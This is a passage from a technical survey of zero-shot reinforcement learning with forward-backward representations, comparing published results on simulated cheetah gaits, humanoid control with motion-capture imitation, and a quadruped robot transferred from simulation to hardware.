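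Averaged over all tests, the forward-backward method reached 81% of the score of an offline TD3 agent trained with the task's reward on the same recordings. With the RND recordings, it reached 85%. The second-best method, at 74%, used Laplacian features, which change slowly as the agent moves but differ between distant parts of the environment.

These percentages measure how much an agent loses by not knowing the reward in advance. A high percentage doesn't mean the body moves well, since the TD3 agent used for comparison may be poor too. Touati and colleagues point out that TD3's weak results on the quadruped with Proto data inflated some of the percentages. The cheetah's raw scores are more informative. Each row of the table shows how one model, trained with one method on one dataset, scored on all four gaits. "Inverse" stands for successor features trained to identify which action led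 from one state to the next.

| Method and recordings | Walk forward | Walk backward | Run forward | Run backward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward-backward, APS | 844 | 981 | 267 | 238 |
| Forward-backward, Proto | 908 | 742 | 210 | 157 |
| Forward-backward, RND | 827 | 793 | 247 | 185 |
| Inverse, APS | 928 | 986 | 432 | 404 |
| Inverse, Proto | 961 | 987 | 333 | 329 |
| Inverse, RND | 401 | 743 | 96 | 160 |
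| Laplacian, APS | 900 | 937 | 198 | 221 |
| Laplacian, Proto | 722 | 798 | 142 | 146 |
| Laplacian, RND | 330 | 499 | 50 | 90 |

The forward-backward agents ran backward somewhat less well than forward, but none succeeded in one direction and failed completely in the other, as the cheetah of Sekar and colleagues did. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of training without a task, because these agents also had exploratory recordings, and Touati and colleagues did not train any of them on recordings of a forward runner.

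Across all the tasks and recordings, only the forward-backward method and the Laplacian features did consistently well, although the Laplacian features did poorly on the cheetah with the RND recordings. The inverse features scored best on all four cheetah gaits with the APS and Proto recordings. With the RND recordings, the forward-backward method scored best on all four, and the inverse features fell far behind it. In the maze, the inverse features scored only 4 to 8, while the forward-backward method scored 326 to 710. The forward-backward method had a high overall average because it was consistent across tasks, but on the cheetah alone other methods often beat it. Touati and colleagues chose the training settings by hand on the walker, so none of the methods were tuned for the cheetah.

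Some versions failed in one direction. With the APS recordings, agents using features trained to predict the next state scored 985 walking backward but only 287 walking forward. Those using features trained to reconstruct the state scored 982 and 404. The recordings were adequate for learning to walk forward, since agents using the inverse features scored 928 on that task with the same data. The margin of error on these averages was at most 54 points, so random seeds don't explain the gaps either. An agent trained on neither reward can therefore handle only one direction well, even with adequate data for both.

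### Why walking scores are so much higher

The cheetah may be moving in much the same way in both tasks, even though its walking scores look close to perfect and its running scores look poor. The walking reward reaches its maximum at 2 metres per second and the running reward at 10, so a steady 2 metres per second earns 1000 points for walking and 200 for running. The forward-backward agent's running score of 247 with the RND recordings corresponds to an average forward speed of about 2.5 metres per second.

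The way the task vector is calculated makes such an overlap likely when the recordings show slow movement. Below 2 metres per second, the walking reward is v/2 and the running reward is v/10, so the walking reward is always five times the running reward. If no recorded state were faster than that, the walking vector would also be exactly five times the running vector. The networks rescale every task vector to the same length, so the agent would use the same policy for both tasks. The agent can distinguish running from walking only if the recordings include faster movement.

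A high score for walking backward therefore shows that the agent can reverse its direction. A score for running backward also depends on how fast the explorer moved, so walking is the better test of whether an agent can handle a new direction.

### Which task vectors the agent practises

Later methods have tried to get more out of the same kind of recordings. One proposal concerns the task vectors used in training. *Improving Zero-Shot Offline RL via Behavioral Task Sampling* argues that random directions are mostly a waste of practice, because the body's possible behaviours differ in only a few directions. If z points in a random direction in d dimensions, the variance of the returns of different policies is on average

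(1/d) × Σ_i λ_i

where λ_i is how much the behaviours vary along direction i. If they varied along a single direction with a variance of 1, the average would be 0.02 with 50 dimensions and 0.001 with 1,000. Good and bad policies would earn almost the same return on most practice tasks, and the learner could hardly tell them apart. In the experiments, agents that practised on random directions did much worse as the number of dimensions rose, and on the cheetah and the walker they came close to complete failure at 750 and 1,000.

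The remedy takes practice tasks from the recordings. The researchers cut out random stretches of behaviour and add up the discounted features along each one to get the task-vector direction that best rewards it. They then fit a smooth distribution to 10,000 such directions and draw task vectors from it. Across five seeds, the average over the cheetah's four gaits rose from 464 to 579. Using the directions without smoothing gave 512. Only the four-gait average is available, so the improvement may have been uneven between forward and backward gaits. It might also be smaller against the method of Touati and colleagues, who already took half of their task vectors from recorded states.

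Sampling tasks from the recordings could be a drawback when the recordings are narrow. Random sampling draws z and −z equally often, so an agent practises the reverse of every task. Sampling from the recordings includes backward running only if some stretches of them correspond to it. The explorer's data presumably contain plenty of such stretches, but they would be rare in a forward runner's data. The researchers acknowledge that feasible but seldom recorded behaviours may be underrepresented.

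### Searching for a better task vector

The agent may also contain a good policy but fail to select it. The usual formula for the task vector averages over the recordings, so rare states have little influence on it, even if the task depends on them. The method in *Zero-Shot Off-Policy Learning* (ZOL) starts from the usual vector and searches nearby for a better one, without changing the networks.

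To judge a candidate without a trial run, ZOL estimates how much more often its policy would take each recorded step than the recordings do:

w(s, a) = policy's share of time on the step / step's share of the recordings ≈ (1 − γ) × W_z · B(s, a)

Here W_z is the average of F over the starting states. The ratio comes directly from the successor measure, so computing it requires no further training. For the runner that crouches and then pushes left, pushing takes up 90% of the discounted time and 20% of the recordings, so its ratio is 4.5. Crouching has a ratio of 0.5. On the reversed task, the weighted average reward is 0.2 × 4.5 × 1 = 0.9 per step, and dividing by 1 − γ = 0.1 gives the correct return of 9.

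The search maximises this estimate, with penalties for extreme ratios and for moving far from the original vector. Longer searches tended to give slightly worse results, probably because the search began to exploit errors in the estimate, much as a policy exploits errors in a world model.

The next table comes from that work and uses the RND recordings. LoLA and ReLA also adjust a pretrained agent's task vector, but they do it by practising in the environment, so their scores are not zero-shot. TD-JEPA learns by predicting how features will change under each policy.

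| Method | Walk forward | Walk backward | Run forward | Run backward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward-backward | 544 | 926 | 125 | 240 |
| ZOL | 640 | 957 | 190 | 263 |
| HILP | 610 | 920 | 190 | 225 |
| TD-JEPA | 635 | 984 | 190 | 334 |
| LoLA, with practice | 801 | 918 | 142 | 190 |
| ReLA, with practice | 469 | 961 | 116 | 245 |

ZOL improved on the forward-backward agent in all four gaits, which supports the idea that the agent contained better policies than the usual formula selected. ZOL also had the highest average over the 16 tasks in the full comparison, though TD-JEPA did better on the cheetah. The published margins of error cover variation over 100 test episodes but not how much the scores would change if the researchers retrained the networks.

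Every method in this table did better backward than forward, at both walking and running. Agents that had trained on neither direction therefore found it easier to move backward, which the agent trained only to move forward had failed to do. In Touati and colleagues' tests, however, the forward-backward method did better forward with recordings from the same type of explorer, so these results don't establish that the cheetah's body favours moving backward. The two works used different training runs and settings, and their scores for the same method differ by as much as many of the methods differ from each other, so scores can't be compared between the two tables.

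### Comparing actions from the same posture

TD-JEPA is also the starting point for a newer method. *TwinJEPA* (You and Du, 2026) describes how TD-JEPA converts each state into two separate lists of features. A network then predicts the future of each list from the other list, an action and a task vector. Training checks each recorded action only against its own outcome, so the features might not capture how two actions from the same posture differ. A cheetah needs to know that difference to choose between pushing itself forward and backward.

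TwinJEPA searches the recordings for pairs of steps that start from nearly the same state but use clearly different actions. For each pair, it picks as the goal the recorded state that makes the rewards of the two outcomes differ most. It also trains the shared features to help predict the size of that difference and which action was better. The policy and the calculation of the task vector stay the same.

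You and Du trained both methods on the cheetah's RND recordings with the same ten random seeds:

| Method | Walk forward | Walk backward | Run forward | Run backward | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TD-JEPA | 893 | 984 | 304 | 371 | 638 |
| TwinJEPA | 963 | 985 | 360 | 379 | 672 |

Almost all of the gain came from the two forward gaits. The score for walking backward was already near the maximum, and running backward improved by only 7 points. The overall gain is uncertain, since TwinJEPA was better with seven of the ten seeds and the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from −1 to 69 points. The average published earlier for TD-JEPA was 689, higher than either result here. When the agents learned from images, TwinJEPA scored 686, slightly lower than TD-JEPA's 695.

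Both agents averaged about 3.7 metres per second when running backward, faster than TD-JEPA ran forward, although nothing in their training had indicated that direction would matter. That is still far below the 10 metres per second needed for the maximum score.

### Rewards that the vector cannot express

A task vector with 50 numbers can't describe every reward. Successor features and forward-backward representations are guaranteed to give an optimal policy only for rewards that are weighted sums of the d features. If two rewards lead to the same vector, the agent behaves identically on both, however different they are. Suppose the features captured the cheetah's velocity but not its rotation. A reward for somersaults might then produce the vector for a speed at which the body happens to rock. None of the cheetah tests above includes a flip, so they don't show whether these agents could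 perform the other two tasks that Sekar and colleagues used.

Adding features can widen the range of rewards the agent can respond to, but it also gives the networks more to learn. A designer who knows roughly what the tasks will involve can instead restrict B's inputs. If B received only the cheetah's velocity, it could use all its features for rewards that depend on velocity, including complicated ones, but the agent could no longer respond to a reward for anything else.

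Some tasks can't be expressed as a sum of separate rewards for each state. Suppose a cheetah should spend half its time running forward and half running backward. This task depends on how the cheetah divides its time, but adding the two running rewards would only make it sprint in whichever direction is faster.

In *Soft Forward-Backward Representations for Zero-shot Reinforcement Learning with General Utilities*, Bagatella, Rupf and colleagues (2026) extend the method to goals that depend on the whole pattern of visits. An ordinary forward-backward agent may learn only policies that always take the same action in a given state. Such policies are enough for ordinary rewards, but an agent asked to use two actions equally often needs to choose between them at random. Their version adds a bonus for randomness during training. The direction of the task vector still describes the reward, and its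 length, between 0 and 1, sets how predictable the policy is.

For a goal without a reward, the agent searches through candidate vectors and uses its model of future visits to estimate which one comes closest to meeting the goal. One such goal was to have the cheetah vary its states and actions as much as possible. The new version reached an entropy of 17.8, compared with 11.7 for the ordinary one. Bagatella and colleagues also found that the new version matched the ordinary one on standard rewards when they kept the randomness low. They did not test a cheetah that had to alternate between directions.

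### Movements missing from the recordings

More features can't make up for missing experience. If a cheetah never moves backward in the recordings, the reward for moving backward is 0 in every recorded state. The average of r(s) × B(s) is then a vector of zeros, and F · z is 0 for every action, so the agent has no basis for choosing between them. If the data included a few accidental backward lurches, the vector would not be zero, but those moments alone would determine its direction. Rescaling it to the standard length would then make the agent follow a weak and possibly misleading signal as strongly as a reliable one.

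A researcher could avoid this by computing the task vector from backward-moving states collected elsewhere. The vector might then be correct, but F would still have to extrapolate to predict where backward pushes lead, and B would not have been trained on the states they lead to. The same gap in training data left Dreamer's new policy without useful experience, although this agent has no world model or reward predictor.

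Touati and colleagues say that their methods, like any offline method, can't cover tasks that differ too much from the recorded actions. ZOL builds this limit into its estimate by setting the ratio w to zero for every step outside the recordings. This keeps imaginary rewards from misleading the search, but it also means that an unrecorded backward run would add nothing to the estimate.

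## Humanoids and real robots

The agents in the previous section learned several gaits because an explorer had already recorded varied movement for them. A humanoid that acts at random soon falls over, so its explorer may record little except falls. A physical robot can also damage itself this way. Researchers have mostly avoided these problems by giving the agent recordings of people moving or by specifying which aspects of its movement to vary, and they run the exploration in a simulator.

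### Different ways of lying on the floor

Tirinzoni, Touati and colleagues (2025), in *Zero-Shot Whole-Body Humanoid Control via Behavioral Foundation Models*, trained agents to move a simulated human figure with 69 controls. One was an ordinary forward-backward agent that gathered its own data, exploring only through random noise in its actions. It averaged 24 points out of a possible 300 over 45 rewards, while TD3 agents trained separately on each reward averaged 250. The forward-backward agent learned roughly how to get up but could not stay standing.

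They also tried METRA, a skill-discovery method that rewards the agent for moving in different directions through a space of learned features. In every run, the humanoid fell down and lay still in various positions. METRA's measure of diversity was still high, which is the failure that Laskin and colleagues had suspected in skill-based agents. When the researchers based the features only on the pelvis's velocity, the humanoid moved around in different directions.

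Tirinzoni and colleagues suspect all existing skill-discovery methods would fail on this body without such help, but they tested only METRA in this form. They didn't try ensemble disagreement, the reward that worked for the cheetah. METRA's inventors had also trained a humanoid to move around, using camera images of a coloured floor and only two skill dimensions. Tirinzoni and colleagues think those choices steered it towards locomotion.

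### Imitating people without a reward

Their own method, FB-CPR, adds 8,902 motion-capture clips to forward-backward training. The clips total about 29 hours and show people walking, dancing, throwing and doing household activities. They record body positions but not joint commands or rewards, so the agent has to work out how to produce the movements.

The method converts each clip into a task vector by averaging B over eight successive states. This is the vector for a task that rewards the agent for being in those states. A discriminator network D then receives a state and a task vector, and estimates the probability that the pair comes from a clip and not from the agent. The agent's imitation reward is

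log( D / (1 − D) )

It is 0 when D is 0.5, 1.39 when D is 0.8 and −1.39 when D is 0.2. A value network Q predicts the discounted sum of these rewards, and the policy maximises

F(s, a, z) · z + α Q(s, a, z)

The first term is the predicted value of the action on task z, as in an ordinary forward-backward agent. The second favours movements that resemble the recordings, and α sets its weight. Because the discriminator also receives the task vector, the agent can't get a high imitation reward by making the same human-looking movement for every task.

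The agent collected 30 million steps of its own experience. At 30 steps a second, that is more than eleven days of continuous movement, and the agent presumably spent much of that time falling. The simulator could run 50 copies at once, but a physical humanoid would probably break during that much trial and error.

### Forward, backward and sideways

Walking backward is a separate task for this humanoid, unlike in the Control Suite, because the rewards specify a direction relative to the way the chest faces. The table gives scores out of 300 and target speeds in metres per second, and the scores for the two sideways directions are averaged. ASE, an older method, also learns from the motion clips, but its discriminator doesn't receive a task vector.

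| Movement | TD3, trained on the task | FB-CPR | ASE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward, speed 2 | 256 | 261 | 224 |
| Backward, speed 2 | 258 | 227 | 238 |
| Sideways, speed 2 | 255 | 218 | 212 |
| Forward, speed 4 | 243 | 235 | 212 |
| Backward, speed 4 | 250 | 206 | 135 |
| Sideways, speed 4 | 247 | 194 | 139 |
| Forward with low pelvis, speed 2 | 275 | 207 | 56 |
| Backward with low pelvis, speed 2 | 280 | 65 | 14 |
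| Sideways with low pelvis, speed 2 | 265 | 222 | 62 |

When upright, the FB-CPR humanoid moved backward nearly as well as forward, although it had no reward for either direction during training. With its pelvis held low, it scored 207 forward but only 65 backward. People seldom walk backward in a crouch, so the recordings of human motion used in training probably contain few examples of it.

Across all 45 rewards, FB-CPR reached 61% of TD3's performance, and a larger version with 288 million parameters reached 72%. The comparison slightly favours TD3, because its scores are the best of five runs and FB-CPR's are averages. FB-CPR failed almost completely at some tasks. It scored 2 and 7 points for rotating in either direction about one of its axes, while TD3 scored about 220. For crawling face down at speed 2, it scored around 20, compared with TD3's 290. Tirinzoni and colleagues acknowledge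 that the method struggles with movements far from the recordings, including those on the ground.

The researchers tested each TD3 agent only on its own task, so the comparison doesn't show how well a humanoid trained only to run forward would run backward.

A higher score also didn't always mean better movement. Fifty people compared videos of the two agents on the reward tasks and judged FB-CPR more human-like in 83% of comparisons and TD3 in 4%.

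### What the motion recordings contribute

FB-CPR had recordings of people performing many of the useful movements, so its success is not evidence that curiosity alone is enough to train a humanoid. About 80% of its training episodes also began in a posture from one of these recordings, so the agent could experience the middle of a stride before it had learned to take one.

When the researchers rewarded the agent for moving fast without specifying a direction, it ran forward. They attribute this to the recordings, in which most running is forward.

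Exploration alone can produce useful data on the walker, so the researchers could compare it with demonstrations. They trained specialist agents on 48 tasks: running, spinning and crawling at various speeds and in various directions. The demonstrations were these agents' movements and examples of reaching set postures. The researchers then tested on 42 other tasks of the same kinds. Each score is a fraction of the score achieved by a TD3 agent trained on that test task.

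| Training | Score |
|---|---|
| Forward-backward, gathering its own data | 0.19 |
| Forward-backward, RND explorer's recordings | 0.52 |
| Forward-backward, RND recordings and demonstrations | 0.60 |
| FB-CPR, gathering its own data and imitating demonstrations | 0.71 |

An explorer's recordings were therefore very useful even without demonstrations. Tirinzoni and colleagues say that RND could not achieve such coverage on the humanoid, but they don't report testing it.

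Good data were not enough for the humanoid either. The researchers trained an offline forward-backward agent on all 30 million steps from an FB-CPR agent's training, and it did substantially worse than FB-CPR. Like the passive agents of Chen and colleagues, the offline agent could not correct its mistakes by acting. But it also lacked the imitation reward, so either difference could explain the result.

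Planning with a world model worked even worse. A planner that tried out actions in the simulator itself averaged 179 points over the 45 rewards. When a learned model of the physics replaced the simulator, the same planner got 3% of TD3's score on a selection of standing and walking tasks. The model had trained on FB-CPR's experience and on recreations of the motion clips. The researchers blame plans that strayed outside these data and prediction errors that accumulated from step to step, which Shyam and colleagues also blamed in their work with a simulated ant.

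### A quadruped that seeks rare movements

Large motion-capture collections don't exist for four-legged robots. In *Maximum Entropy Behavior Exploration for Sim2Real Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*, Hu, Armengol Urpí and colleagues (2026) therefore trained a forward-backward agent without one, on a simulated Unitree Go2, a quadruped with 12 controls. When the agent explored by following random task vectors, its data became less varied as training went on, and it dragged its feet. A penalty for sliding feet and jerky movement reduced the dragging but made exploration worse, probably because the robot could avoid the penalty by standing still.

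Their method, FB-MEBE, tries to maximise the entropy of the behaviour in the replay data:

H = − Σ p log p

Suppose the robot's velocities fall into four ranges, with 70% of the data in one range and 10% in each of the others. The entropy is 0.94. If the data were spread evenly, it would be 1.39, the maximum. Ideally the data would match the tasks to come, but those tasks aren't known in advance, so the agent spreads its experience as widely as it can.

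To do this, it estimates how common each recorded state is, picks a state as a goal and uses the state's B as the task vector. The chance of picking a state s is proportional to

( q(s) + ε )^(−β)

where q is the estimated density, ε is a small constant and β is 2. If one region is a tenth as dense as another of the same size, each state in it is about 100 times as likely to become a goal. The sparse region contains a tenth as many states, so the agent heads there about ten times as often. It chooses 80% of its task vectors in this way and the rest at random.

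The researchers tested the agent in simulation on 17 velocity commands and 17 body orientations, which it received as rewards only after training. The velocity reward multiplies together three factors, for velocity, turning rate and tilt. The velocity factor is

exp( −( error / 0.3 )² )

with the error in metres per second. It falls to 0.37 when the error is 0.3 and to 0.02 when it is 0.6, so a robot that stands still earns almost nothing if the command is to walk at 1 metre per second.

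Over five seeds, FB-MEBE had the most varied behaviour of the forward-backward agents tested and the best average performance on the velocity tasks. Its advantage was largest at high speeds, which were rare in the data collected by the agent that used random task vectors. On the orientation tasks, FB-MEBE only matched the best alternative overall, which also used recorded states as goals but didn't favour rare ones. FB-MEBE did better at steep angles and worse at small ones, presumably because it spent less time near its ordinary posture.

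Another comparison suggests that the improvement came from the data. The researchers kept the rare goals for exploring but trained the networks on ordinary goals, and found no significant difference on the velocity tasks.

This is better evidence for exploration than the FB-CPR results, since the robot had no movements to imitate, but the designers did help it. For the velocity tasks the agent measured rarity only in forward and sideways velocity, and for the orientation tasks only in the direction of gravity relative to its body. The designers had therefore chosen the quantities that the test rewards would depend on, but not their values. When choosing velocity goals, they also ignored states in which the robot tilted by more than 21.5 degrees, so that it wouldn't seek out the high speeds of a fall. These choices avoid much of the over-exploration that complex bodies can cause, and the method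 might do much worse if it had to vary everything at once. Hu and colleagues note that density estimates become less accurate with more dimensions.

### From simulation to hardware

Hu and colleagues then ran the trained policy on a physical Go2 without further training. They had varied friction, body mass and sensor noise in simulation so that the policy would not depend on exact values. A combined reward covered velocity, orientation and height. The robot followed joystick commands and could combine them, for instance by walking forward with its body pitched at 15 degrees. Hu and colleagues describe the movements as stable and natural but give no scores for the hardware tests, so it is unclear how much performance the robot lost outside the simulator.

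The experiment shows that skills learned through reward-free exploration can still work on a real robot. This is useful because the robot can then take on a new command without new training. The experiment doesn't show that a robot can explore safely, because all the exploration took place in simulation.

Hu and colleagues describe an earlier system, BFM-Zero (2025), as the first use of forward-backward learning on a physical robot, a humanoid that relied on motion-capture data. BFM-Zero can track motions and reach goals without retraining, according to *OMG* (2026), which presents a system for turning speech, text and other inputs into humanoid movement.

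These agents mainly sense their own bodies, and Tirinzoni and colleagues say that FB-CPR cannot handle objects. *I-BFM* (October 2026) extends this type of model to handling objects. It reports varied interactions and recovery from failures, in simulation and on a physical humanoid.

### Finding the task vector by trial

A robot also needs the right task vector to use what it has learned. The usual formula gives rare states little influence. FB-CPR gives highly rewarded states more influence by multiplying each state's term by exp(10r), where r is the state's reward. A state with a reward of 1 then counts about 300 times as much as one with a reward of 0.5, instead of twice as much. *Zero-Shot Off-Policy Learning* applied its search for better task vectors to a pretrained FB-CPR humanoid and further improved its scores, as it had with the cheetah.

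Neither method works if the reward comes from a person's reaction to what the robot does, because both need the rewards of many recorded states. *Exploration and Online Transfer with Behavioral Foundation Models* deals with this case by letting the agent try out task vectors. After each step, the agent uses the rewards so far to estimate the correct vector, ẑ, by linear regression. It then chooses the z that maximises

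ψ(s, z) · ẑ + √β × uncertainty( ψ(s, z) )

The first term is the return the policy for z should earn if the estimate is right. The second term is larger if that policy would visit states whose rewards the agent knows little about, and β sets its weight.

Suppose each feature marks one region of a map. With β = 1, one expected visit to a region the agent has visited 100 times adds about 1/√100 = 0.1, and one to a region it has visited four times adds 1/√4 = 0.5. The agent goes to the less familiar region unless it expects at least 0.4 more reward in the other. Only the task vector changes, and the networks stay fixed.

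In a grid of 81 squares with noisy rewards, the agent could follow the best policy after about 100 to 150 steps. The researchers tested it on ten random tasks and tuned β by hand. They also generated every reward from the agent's own nine features, so a suitable task vector always existed.

They have not tried the method on a robot. It might be safer than random exploration, since the robot would only use behaviours it had already practised. But the method can choose a new task vector at every step. That is harmless in a grid, whereas a humanoid that switched policies mid-stride might fall.
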